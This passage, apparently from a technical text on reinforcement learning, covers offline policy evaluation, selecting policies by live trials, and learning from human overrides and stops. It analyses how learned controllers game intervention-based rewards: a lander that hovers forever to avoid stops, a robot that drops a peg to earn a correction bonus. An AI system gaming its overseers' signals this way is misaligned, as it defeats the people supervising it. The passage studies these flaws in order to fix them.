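| 0 | 38% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 922 |
| 2 | 18% | 1,843 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2,765 or more |

The standard deviation of the estimate is 910, slightly more than the true value. Reducing it to 5% of the true value would take about 409,000 episodes. With twenty decisions per episode and still 1,000 records, the standard deviation would be about 29,000.

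Real policies usually resemble the old controller more closely than this, but they also make more decisions. A traffic-light policy that makes 360 choices an hour, and matches the old controller with 95% probability at each, would match it on every choice in an hour about once in 100 million hours. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis records have the same problem, with few complete matches.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each reward only by the fractions up to that moment, since later actions cannot affect it. The first reward in the example then has a weight of 2 in half the episodes, but the tenth still has a weight of 1,024 in one episode out of 1,024. Other methods avoid multiplying the fractions by estimating how much more often each state and action would occur under the new policy than in the records, but this estimate is learned and can be wrong.

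### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation replaces the weights with a new critic, trained to evaluate one fixed policy:

1. Start with any estimate Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, calculate r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the candidate would take next.
3. Fit a new Q to these numbers, and go back to step 2 until the estimates settle.
4. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the recorded starting states.

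This method doesn't multiply weights, so its estimate varies much less from one set of records to another. Step 2 also uses the candidate's own next action instead of the highest-valued one, so it doesn't select for overestimates as offline training can.

The drawback is bias, because the new critic still has to estimate the value of actions missing from the records, such as making a side street wait 200 seconds. It learns from the same records as the critic that trained the candidate, and often has a similar design, so it may well make the same mistake. Collecting more records of the old controller won't fix this, because they will be missing the same actions.

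Small errors also accumulate. If the fit overstates every step's value by b, the final estimate is too high by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 vehicle per step becomes an error of 100 vehicles. Doubly robust methods are meant to limit the bias by starting from a critic's estimate and using importance weights only to correct it, but the corrections can vary as much as the weights.

A team may also train several evaluation critics for the same policy and must then choose among them. Van der Laan and colleagues multiply each critic's errors on held-back data by the difference between its estimates and a rival's, then average the products. In the green-light example, the correct critic's errors of −9 and +9 cancel, so its average is zero. The wrong critic is off by −5 for a clear exit and +5 for a blocked one, and it differs from its rival by the same amounts, so both products are 25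 and so is their average. The full method subtracts a penalty and picks the critic whose worst result against any rival is smallest. They found it competitive with an earlier tournament of this kind on robot benchmarks. The method helps a team choose a better estimate of a policy's return, but it adds no data about actions that nobody took.

Some teams skip the extra critic and rank each candidate policy by the estimates of the critic it was trained with. This worked for bus holding in *From Observation to Intervention*, where the average critic value after training separated high-return policies from low-return ones. It failed badly on some of Li and colleagues' tasks, as the results below show.

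### Estimating human feedback from records

Even an accurate estimate of a policy's task return does not measure what people will think of the policy. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied two systems in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* in which people judged the result only at the end. One adjusted electrical brain stimulation in four people with Parkinson's disease. The other tutored 1,288 students over five academic years, deciding for each problem whether the student should attempt it alone, get hints or see the solution.

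A single final score is hard to use because it could reflect anything that happened in the episode. The stimulation sessions lasted about 300 steps, and importance sampling has to weight a score given at the end by the probability ratios for every step. Feedback also depends on things the records may omit, such as how active a patient was that day, so two identical recordings can have different ratings.

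The task reward is a poor substitute for the human score. For the brain stimulators, the reward penalised strong stimulation, which drains the battery, and excess activity in a band of brain signals linked to the disease. The human score combined the patient's satisfaction rating with measures of hand speed and tremor. Gao and colleagues compared six policies for each patient and found rank correlations between reward and human score of −0.6, −0.2, 0.09 and 0.09. For the students, whose human score was their improvement between two exams, the yearly rank correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.16.

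The ordinary (Pearson) correlations for the four patients were all negative, between −0.28 and −0.60. Adding a constant to every reward leaves a correlation unchanged, so Gao and colleagues cannot be right that the correlations are negative because rewards are penalties and human scores are positive. Unless the penalties entered the calculation as positive amounts, policies that earned higher rewards tended to do worse with the patients. Six policies per patient are too few to rule out chance.

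Gao and colleagues propose spreading the final score over the steps before it. A neural network assigns each step a value so that the discounted values add up to the final score and similar situations get similar values. Standard off-policy evaluation can then treat these values as rewards. Gao and colleagues tested the method on the tutoring program by predicting the results of four policies that ran in the fifth year from the previous four years of records.

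With importance sampling, spreading the final score reduced the average error to 0.57, compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two simpler ways of handling that score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results rose to 0.80, from 0.47 and 0.40. But the loss from deploying the top-ranked policy was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.36 for both simpler methods. For three of the four evaluation methods tested, spreading the score did not reduce this loss below that of the better simple method. More accurate estimates therefore did not reliably lead to a better choice of policy, although the test was small, with four policies and 140 students.

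Disagreement with an operator is even harder to estimate from logs, because they only show when she overrode the old controller. She could mark what she would have done in a sample of logged states, but the new policy may reach states that the old controller didn't. The disagreement part of the online score is therefore largely unknown until a candidate policy runs.

### Lower bounds on performance

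The estimates above are single numbers, and the candidate with the highest one may just be the one whose return was overestimated most. A high-confidence lower bound is a value that the policy's true average return should exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using such intervals to decide whether a policy can be deployed. A narrow interval centred above the old controller's return supports deployment, whereas a wide one means that the data are insufficient to decide.

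Suppose the old controller gets 900 vehicles an hour through a junction. One candidate has an estimate of 950 with a standard error of 60, and another has 920 with a standard error of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% lower bounds are:

$$950 - 1.645 \times 60 = 851 \qquad\qquad 920 - 1.645 \times 10 = 904$$

Only the second candidate passes, although the first has the higher estimate.

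The bell-curve formula is unsafe for importance sampling. In the coin-toss example, a set of records with one matching episode has a standard error of about 922, so the bound falls below zero and is useless for certifying a policy. A set with no matches is worse, because the formula gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty. Other bounds don't assume a bell curve, but they are extremely wide with weights as large as 1,024.

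Testing many candidates also weakens the guarantee. If twenty candidates are all slightly worse than the old controller, about one will pass a 95% test by luck. Requiring 99.75% confidence for each keeps the chance of any false pass at about 5%. Even then, the bound covers only average performance under the recorded conditions, so a policy could average more than 900 vehicles an hour and still cause a rare collision.

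### Choosing by trial

Running the candidates avoids the guesswork about untried actions. Li and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must find the best machine while paying to try each one. Their method deploys every candidate for one episode. After that, it always deploys the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = \hat S_i + \beta\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}}$$

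Here Ŝ_i is the candidate's average online score so far, n_i is the number of episodes it has run, and β sets how strongly the rule favours candidates with few episodes. A candidate therefore gets another trial if it has scored well or if little is known about it. Li and colleagues used β = 1.

They compared this rule with picking a candidate at random and with picking the one whose critic had the highest estimates. The last column shows the best score from evaluating each of the five candidates separately for 20 episodes.

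| Task | Highest critic estimate | Random choice | Upper confidence bound | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Traffic light | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Choosing the policy with the highest critic estimate selected the best candidate on Hopper but the worst on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah policy had been trained without a penalty on unfamiliar actions to hold down its critic's estimates. It is therefore unfair to compare estimates from critics trained with different penalties.

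The upper confidence bound did well on all four tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that it can identify the best candidate in about 100 trials. That is probably overstated for HalfCheetah. If each candidate scores the same in every episode, the rule runs the best one in only about 34 of the first 100 episodes, and the next two in about 27 each. The reported average of 72 disagreements is consistent with that split, since those three candidates had 59, 131 and 49. The rule had probably identified a good group but not the best candidate within it, which matters little when their scores are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90.

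### What the trials cost

The published results average the last ten episodes of each run, so they leave out the price of the search. The formula makes it possible to estimate that price. Take a HalfCheetah candidate that scores 0.46 and a better one that scores 0.91. After four episodes, the weaker candidate's bound is still above the better one's score:

$$0.46 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 4} = 0.96 \qquad\qquad 0.46 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 5} = 0.907$$

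The rule can therefore deploy it a fifth time, and its bound stays below 0.91 only after that. At 554 disagreements per episode, it would have 2,216 disagreements over four deployments and 2,770 over five. The better candidate would have had 288 over four episodes or 360 over five.

These deployments are also spread out. If all five HalfCheetah candidates remain available and their scores are constant, the weakest one runs in episode 1 and again in about episodes 16, 53, 173 and 839. At one episode a day, an operator who assumed after the second month that the bad policy would not run again could see it return in the sixth.

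On the traffic light task, the worst candidate had 1,641 disagreements in a single episode. By the same calculation, it would be selected once more, around episode 67, for a total of 3,282 disagreements. The worst Hopper candidate, which falls over almost immediately, would be selected again around episode 51. Li and colleagues argue that their exploration is safer than ordinary trial and error because it uses only well-trained policies, but nothing in offline training indicated that this Hopper candidate would fail.

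The rule is too optimistic. It gives a policy a higher bound when there is less evidence about it, so it favors deploying the least-known policies. That makes sense for slot machines, where the worst result is a lost coin, but for an insulin pump, a lack of evidence is a reason to delay deployment.

The theory behind the rule also gives little weight to this danger because it uses cumulative regret, the total difference in score between the best candidate and the one deployed in each episode. Deploying the weak HalfCheetah candidate five times adds 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 to that total, or about 0.002 per episode over 1,000 episodes. The average regret shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, even if someone was injured in one of those five episodes.

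### Combining records with trials

Records can still make trials more efficient, even when they can't settle the choice alone. Konyushkova and colleagues use off-policy estimates as a starting point and then decide which candidate to run next. Each estimate counts as one noisy observation, and each trial adds another. Suppose the records give a candidate 800 with a standard deviation of 100, while single trials vary with a standard deviation of 50. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance, three trials that average 700 bring the combined estimate to:

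$$\frac{800/100^2 + 3 \times 700/50^2}{1/100^2 + 3/50^2} = 708$$

A poor initial estimate therefore loses most of its influence after a few trials.

The method also uses each trial to learn about similar candidates. It judges similarity by the average difference between two policies' actions across a sample of recorded states. For discrete actions, this is the disagreement rate from the previous section, applied to two candidates instead of a candidate and a supervisor. If two policies nearly always act alike, a trial of one also changes the estimate for the other. The number of trials needed then depends more on how many distinct kinds of policy there are than on how many candidates the team trained. This measure can miss important differences, because two policies can agree in 99% of states and differ in the one where a mistake causes a crash.

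Across simulated control tasks and Atari games, this approach soon found better policies than off-policy estimates or dividing trials evenly among the policies. But Konyushkova and colleagues judge the approach by the policy it recommends at the end, so a disastrous trial does not count against it.

Bozkurt and colleagues extended the idea to candidates that change during the trials. The policy that performs best before fine-tuning may be a poor one to fine-tune, and a weak policy may improve quickly. They trained 16 candidates on each of 16 datasets from four simulated walking robots, using four algorithms with two batch sizes and two learning rates. They used fitted Q-evaluation to set the order for trying untried candidates.

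Each round spends 10,000 time steps on fine-tuning one candidate and another 10,000 on evaluating it. A simple statistical model then forecasts the candidate's value from its last two values:

$$v_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{t-1} + \beta_2 v_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

The size of the random term ε_t can change over time, since some candidates fluctuate more than others. The program simulates 100 possible futures for a candidate over the remaining budget and takes the 95th percentile at each future round. The highest of these percentiles is the candidate's bound. If that bound falls below another candidate's, the program switches to the other candidate. Untried candidates start with the estimated value of the policy that collected the data.

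The scores below range from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best policy any candidate could have reached with the given budget.

| Method | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best off-policy estimate, no fine-tuning | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Best off-policy estimate, then fine-tuned | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Online evaluation of all 16, no fine-tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Adaptive selection with fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

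Testing the candidates online produces the largest gain. A budget of 160,000 steps allows 10,000 steps per candidate, or ten full-length episodes. Choosing a policy this way raised the average score from 31.0 to 78.5, almost equal to the 79.0 of the best untuned candidate. Fine-tuning the policy chosen by off-policy evaluation helped much less, and Bozkurt and colleagues found that it sometimes made a policy worse.

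The further 6.5-point gain from adaptive selection depends heavily on one dataset, which consists of random movements by the Hopper robot. None of the candidates trained on it were good. Online evaluation scored 3.8 on this dataset, while adaptive selection reached 62.1 by fine-tuning. Without this dataset, the average advantage is about 3 points. A team that already has a good candidate may gain little from fine-tuning during selection.

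*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, the follow-up from July 2026, drops off-policy estimates because of their limited accuracy. It fine-tunes and evaluates every candidate once, then uses each one's recent trend to decide which to continue fine-tuning. On 23 datasets with a million steps each, it scored 82.3 on average, compared with 64.3 for fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate and 63.1 for dividing the budget among all 16. The best candidate without fine-tuning scored 28.6, partly because scores are measured against a maximum that rises with the budget. The method did poorly on a swimming robot and a four-legged one. Their policies took a long time to show any improvement, so it could use up the budget before finding one worth continuing.

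Both studies took place in simulation, with no human feedback and no penalty for falls or other harm during the search. The number of steps they used would also be large for a real system. At one decision every ten seconds, a traffic light would need 18.5 days of continuous operation for 160,000 steps and 116 days for a million. These results support testing candidates before committing to one, but they don't show that the testing should be done on live traffic.

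### Making the trials safer

A team can keep the efficiency of trials but count uncertainty against a candidate, rather than in its favor as the rule does. Before any trial, it can reject candidates whose lower bound is too low, using records where they are adequate and simulation where they are not. It should also exclude any candidate with too little evidence for a useful bound. In Gao and colleagues' brain-stimulation tests, clinicians similarly screened the policies first, and specialists set the range within which a policy could vary the stimulation.

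The team can also limit how much performance it gives up while testing candidates. Suppose the current controller scores 0.80 per episode, no episode can score below zero, and the team wants to keep at least 90% of the current total. Over ten episodes, the current controller would score 8.0. If an unknown candidate runs one of those episodes and scores zero, the other nine still total 7.2, which is exactly 90% of 8.0. The team can therefore test a candidate in one episode out of ten. This limit protects average performance, but drivers in the test episode could still be harmed, so collisions and other serious harm need a separate limit that good performance cannot offset.

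Short supervised trials reduce the damage from each bad choice. If the supervisor stops any trial that exceeds 30 disagreements in its first 100 steps, the HalfCheetah candidate with 559 disagreements per 1,000 steps would run for only about 55 steps, assuming its disagreements are evenly spread. The best candidate would have about six disagreements in 100 steps and could continue. A human supervisor would need a similar rule based on her interventions.

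*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related way to reduce the number of trials. The method rates each candidate by its worst episode, so evaluation can end as soon as one episode scores below the current policy's rating. This suits safety better than an average does, because good episodes can't offset a very bad one. It can also reject a sound policy after one unlucky episode, so somebody should check whether an outside event, such as a burst water main, caused the low score.

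Conditions have to be comparable too. If a team runs one candidate on Monday and another on Sunday, differences between the days can affect the results. The team can instead alternate candidates across the same hours of several similar days and include the current controller as a baseline. Throughout, a supervisor should be ready to take over, and the team should be able to switch back to the current controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy that collects new data is an online control system and has to meet the safety requirements for one, even if the team calls the deployment a test.

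## Turning human feedback into policy updates

When a supervisor takes over from a running policy, the learner needs a rule for updating the policy from the intervention. Suppose the traffic operator gives the side street a green light while the policy is keeping the main road green. The learner could copy her choice, penalise whatever led her to step in, make the policy try her action more often, or record only that she preferred her action to the policy's. Each rule assumes something different about her, for instance that her action was the best one available, or that she steps in whenever something is wrong. If the assumption is false, the update can make the policy worse.

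### Copying the operator's action

Li and colleagues treat every override as an example to copy. The system logs the state, the expert's action, the reward and the next state only at steps where the expert takes over. At the end of the episode, the learner uses the log to update the critic and the policy, then clears the log.

For the robots, the learner first reduces the critic's Bellman error on the logged steps. It then adjusts the policy to maximise:

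$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s,\pi(s)) \;-\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$$

Here 𝒟 is the log and a is the expert's action. The critic's term favours actions with a high estimated return, and the imitation term penalises distance from the expert's action.

The formula has no weight to balance the two terms, so the balance depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the expert chose a command of 0.5 for a single motor, and the critic's estimate is −(π(s) − 0.2)², which peaks at 0.2. The sum of the two terms is highest halfway between these commands, at 0.35. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the critic's estimates also grow tenfold, and the best command moves to 0.23. The expert's command now has little influence on the policy, although the task has not changed. A team using this method should add a weight or rescale the critic's estimates.

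The traffic light has no separate policy network, because it simply picks the phase with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues therefore train the critic itself to rank the expert's phase first, by adding a margin loss to the squared Bellman error:

$$\max_{a'}\Big[Q(s,a') + \Delta\,\mathbf{1}\{a' \neq a\}\Big] - Q(s,a)$$

The margin Δ is 1. If the critic estimates −28 for the policy's phase and −30 for the expert's, the loss is (−28 + 1) − (−30) = 3. The loss reaches zero once the critic's estimate for the expert's phase is at least 1 higher than its estimate for every other phase.

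The margin loss changes what the critic's estimates mean. It forces a gap of 1 between the estimates for two phases even when both lead to the same return. The log contains only the expert's actions, so no recorded reward contradicts a lower estimate for the rejected phase. Training can therefore satisfy the margin by lowering the estimate for that phase, whether or not it was worse.

Fine-tuning brought all four policies closer to the expert and barely changed their returns:

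| Task | Disagreements before | Disagreements after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93 | 67 | 7,362 | 7,353 |
| Hopper | 264 | 81 | 3,368 | 3,374 |
| Walker2d | 253 | 118 | 3,787 | 3,843 |
| Traffic light | 457 | 147 | 906 | 928 |

Disagreements fell by between 28% and 69%, while no return changed by more than 3%. Li and colleagues' figures do not fit their statement that they fine-tuned the worst candidate for each task. The traffic-light policy they started from had 457 disagreements, while another candidate had 1,641. The Hopper candidate that kept falling over had a return of 39, which does not match the 3,368 in the table unless the expert's overrides were keeping it upright. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that overrides can repair a policy that fails at its task.

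The method also needs many overrides. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the traffic light for 100 episodes. Even at the final rate of 147 overrides per episode, the expert would have supplied 14,700. A program can easily supply that many, but it is unrealistic to expect an operator to do so.

Emptying the log after each episode keeps the updates small, which Li and colleagues want because the controller has to work in real time. But each correction then affects only one update. If the operator overrides the light once to let an ambulance through, her example is gone from the log that evening, and later updates can undo what the policy learned from it.

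### From HG-DAgger to HIL-SERL

In DAgger (2011), an expert labels states that the learner's own policy has reached with the correct action, so the training data include situations caused by the learner's mistakes. HG-DAgger (2019) replaced this labelling with takeovers, in which a person watching the robot takes control when it goes wrong. The learner copies the person's actions, without using a critic or a reward.

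HG-DAgger does not use the timing of the takeover. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a robot trained this way can learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them. For example, a gripper might become very good at standing a cup back up but keep knocking it over.

Sirius (2023) also learns by copying, but it trains on the robot's own actions as well as the person's. It weights the recorded data by an estimate of how much the person trusted the robot, so robot actions that the person allowed to continue can serve as examples. This matters because the robot acts alone for most of a typical session.

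HIL-SERL, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, returned to reinforcement learning. It stores human takeovers alongside the robot's own attempts, and a critic learns from the task's reward which actions were worth repeating. The policy can therefore outperform its operator, but it needs a reliable signal of success and often a lot of practice. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. HIL-SERL failed to learn either task within the steps allowed, which were 8,000 for one and 12,000 for the other.

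### Penalising whatever led to a stop

When an operator stops the robot, the learner has no action to copy, but it can still treat the stop as a penalty. RLIF, a method from 2024, gives the policy a reward of −1 when someone intervenes and 0 otherwise, then trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't need the task's own reward or an operator who can drive the robot. This reward assumes that a policy is good if nobody interrupts it.

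Pronovost and colleagues show when this assumption holds. They write φ(s, a) for the probability that the supervisor stops the controller when it takes action a in state s. If d(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps counting for less, its stop rate is:

$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)$$

This sum is linear in d. The shares that all possible policies can produce form a many-sided solid, so the sum reaches its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face. Avoiding stops determines the policy's behaviour completely if the minimum is at a single corner, but if it covers a large face, many different policies have the lowest possible stop rate.

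Their example is Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a small spacecraft must touch down on a pad. The supervisor stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. In a simplified version, a policy mixes three behaviours: landing gently, hovering and diving. The shares of the three add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. Only diving leads to a stop, so the stop rate is zero along the whole edge between the policy that always lands and the one that always hovers.

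The policy trained with RLIF learned to avoid the ground. It never landed, but it also never triggered an intervention, so it would get a perfect score if measured by intervention rate.

Pronovost and colleagues call a way of intervening informative if the policies with the lowest stop rate differ little in true return, measured as the difference between the best and the worst of them. Suppose an operator stops the traffic light whenever it departs from the best phase. If there is always a single best phase, only one policy has the lowest stop rate and the difference is zero. If she acts only when a queue blocks the next junction, the policies with the lowest stop rate include some that leave a side street waiting for four minutes. Most operators probably intervene more like this, since they watch several junctions and act mainly when there is serious trouble.

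### Using the earlier policy to fill in the task

The stops in the lander example rule out diving but contain no information about landing. The policy that was flying the craft before fine-tuning may contain some. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses it as a reference policy and penalises departures from it. RIFT maximises:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(-\varphi(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

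Here π₀ is the reference policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the reference policy's, and is zero if they match. The weight ω sets the price of a departure. For a single decision, the solution is:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{-\varphi(a)/\omega}$$

The new policy keeps the old probabilities but scales down any action that leads to stops. Suppose the reference policy dives 60% of the time, lands 30% and hovers 10%, and every dive leads to a stop:

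| | Land | Hover | Dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| RIFT with ω = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| RIFT with ω close to zero | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| RLIF | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With a small ω, the stops eliminate diving, and the policy keeps the reference policy's three-to-one ratio of landing to hovering. RLIF does not use a reference ratio, and its training algorithm favours varied actions, so in this example it lands and hovers equally often.

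Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT cannot raise the stop rate, and that it lowers the rate unless the reference policy already has the lowest one possible. The first result follows from the objective, which penalizes a policy for departing from the reference policy. The reference policy itself has no penalty, so its score is the negative of its stop rate. Since the penalty is never negative, any policy that scores at least as well must have a stop rate no higher than the reference policy's.

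The guarantee doesn't cover how well the policy performs the task. Suppose the reference policy dives 60% of the time and hovers otherwise, and half of its dives end in a safe landing. Before fine-tuning, it lands in 30% of its attempts. RIFT removes the dives, so the policy only hovers and is never stopped, but it also never lands. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that when several behaviours tie for the lowest stop rate, no fixed way of choosing among them is best for every possible task.

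The proofs depend on assumptions that real controllers only approximate. They assume that the learner finds the exact best policy among all possible policies, whereas a neural network finds a rough solution in a limited set. They also assume that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action, which excludes a supervisor who reacts late or loses patience. The analysis of how RIFT chooses among stop-free policies also assumes that at least one such policy exists.

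Pronovost and colleagues tested several of these conditions by breaking them in simulation. A program played the supervisor, and the final tests measured how often the lander succeeded without it:

| Stops during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 62% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| 95% chance of missing each warranted stop | 53% | 97% |
| False stops in about 90% of episodes | 67% | 91% |
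| False stops in about 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

With these programmed supervisors, RIFT tolerated missed stops far better than very frequent false stops. A missed stop only weakens the penalty, while a false stop ends the episode, so the learner never sees what would have followed.

The reference policy is as important as the algorithm. In another test, Pronovost and colleagues trained the reference policy using only the penalty for stops, so it contained no information beyond what the stops provided. It succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT made no meaningful difference. A team that starts with such a policy needs another source of information about the task, such as demonstrations.

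Pronovost and colleagues used no human supervisors, and their runs lasted 2.5 million steps. A traffic light making one decision every ten seconds would take about 289 days to complete that many. RIFT can reuse old data, which would help, but the experiments do not establish how few stops by a human supervisor would be enough.

Their work also shows that ordinary reinforcement learning code may treat a stop as the end of the task, because it ends the episode, and so train the critic to predict no further reward. In one test, this alone led the lander to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, even though the stops carried no penalty. RIFT instead adds the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode had merely been cut short.

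The same mistake could teach a traffic light controller to trigger stops. Suppose a designer adds a stop penalty of −1 to a reward based on queues. The queue reward is −10, the next state has an estimated value of −25, and γ is 0.9. The critic's target should be −10 − 1 + 0.9 × (−25) = −33.5. If the code treats the stop as final, the target is −11. Stopping then looks much better than continuing because the target leaves out the queue that remains after the stop.

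### Treating an override as a hint

Copying an override assumes that the operator's action was right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy, so they designed Q-OIL to encourage the policy to explore the operator's actions without committing to them. The method adds a small bonus, b, to the task's reward for each action taken under human control. The task's reward reinforces the action if it leads to success, and otherwise the policy can switch to a better one.

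Q-OIL trains two critics. The task critic learns the ordinary long-term return, and the optimistic critic adds the bonus. At each recorded step, they move towards these targets:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Task critic:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \\ \text{Optimistic critic:}\quad & r + b\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{override}\} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \end{aligned}$$

Here a′ is the action the policy would take next. The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic estimate, and a small imitation term draws it towards the operator's actions. Both targets use the task critic to estimate the value of later steps, so the bonus affects only the step at which the operator acted.

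A single critic would pass the bonus back to the mistake that caused the takeover. Suppose a robot can place a peg correctly and earn a reward of 1 ten steps later, or drop it and finish after fifteen steps. With γ = 0.9, the correct action is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and the drop is worth 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21. After the drop, the operator takes over for three steps, each with a bonus of 0.5. Once the policy has learned to copy those three actions, a single critic estimates the value of dropping the peg as:

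$$0.21 + 0.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3) = 1.43$$

The robot would then drop the peg to collect the bonus for picking it up. With two critics, the estimate for the drop stays at 0.21. A smaller bonus can also hide the problem. With b = 0.05, the single critic's estimate of the drop is 0.33, just below the 0.35 for the correct action.

Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robots. Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable, while performance with a single critic fell as the bonus grew. In a 20 × 20 grid navigation task, the single critic's estimates rose in every square the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching the goal.

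Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus does no lasting harm because its share of the training data shrinks as the operator intervenes less. That argument is incomplete, because if every record of an action in a given state comes from an override, all those records carry the bonus, however much other data the learner collects. The bonus fades there only when the policy takes the action by itself, without the bonus being added. The team's sessions on real robots were also short, and on one task the operator still controlled 18% of the steps over the whole session.

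Teegavarapu and colleagues tried three tasks on a single-armed robot: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. They report success rates 10–50% higher than with the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised the training, and each test consisted of 10 to 20 episodes.

Two further tasks used a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in one task and pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in the other. The comparison method was the same algorithm without the bonus.

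| Task | Method | Full task completed | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Without bonus | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| Backpack | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
| Coffee beans | Without bonus | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |
| Coffee beans | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |

The backpack result is too large to attribute to luck in the test episodes. The coffee result is weaker, since two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues appear to have trained each method only once per task, so either result could also depend on chance variation between training runs.

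### Learning which option the supervisor prefers

An override also contains a comparison, because the operator rejected one action and chose another. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record both. Besides learning from the task's reward, their policy adjusts its action π(s) to reduce:

$$\beta(s)\,\Big(\lVert \pi(s) - a_{\text{human}} \rVert - \lVert \pi(s) - a_{\text{rejected}} \rVert\Big)$$

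The policy moves towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. If the rejected command is 0 and the operator's is 0.5, the expression in brackets falls from 0.5 to −0.5 as the new command rises from 0 to 0.5, and stays at −0.5 for any higher command. The comparison gives a direction, and the critic determines how far the command moves. This suits rough joystick input better than copying the operator's action does, but a poor critic could push the robot well past the correction.

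The weight β(s) is meant to reduce the operator's influence once the policy has caught up with her. In states with overrides, the learner sets its target from the difference between the critic's estimates for the operator's action and the policy's current action, using a function that turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{policy}}))}}$$

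Mo and colleagues' tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the estimates can differ by at most about 1, apart from a bonus the algorithm adds for varied actions. The target therefore ranges from about 0.27 to 0.73, and is 0.5 when the two actions look equally good. The operator keeps much of her influence even after the policy outperforms her. The weight probably matters more for separating states with overrides from those without, because another part of the training pushes the weight towards zero in states without overrides.

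Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand. They report faster learning and less human effort than with earlier methods, including HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger. In the bell task, a policy trained without the preferences moved sideways near the button, but the operator wanted the arm to come down from above. Both movements could ring the bell, so the reward alone did not distinguish them.

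Supervisors can also compare recordings after the event. Many methods model these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a recording with estimated return R_A beats one with R_B with probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Under a logistic preference model, the supervisor has a 50% chance of preferring either of two behaviors with equal returns, and an 88% chance of preferring the one with the higher return when the returns differ by 2. The learner finds the reward estimates that best explain her answers, then uses them to train the policy. This assumes that her answers reflect one stable reward, with random errors that become rarer as the difference in returns grows.

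Learning a driving policy from scratch with human feedback would take many questions and a lot of bad driving. BRIDGE, the method in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), first trains a policy to imitate expert demonstrations that contain no rewards. It then fine-tunes the result with preferences while the policy is in use, weighting the demonstrations and preferences by their uncertainty.

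The paper proves a bound on total regret during online learning, and the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows because demonstrations leave fewer policies to compare. In a simplified case where the supervisor never errs and the learner eliminates one policy per comparison, finding the best of 1,024 policies takes 1,023 comparisons. If the demonstrations rule out all but 16, it takes 15, and the controller spends far less time running bad policies.

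In simulated tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitating experts or learning from preferences alone. Extra demonstrations still leave out situations the experts never encountered, and a bound on regret does not limit the harm in any one trial.

### Post-training on real robots

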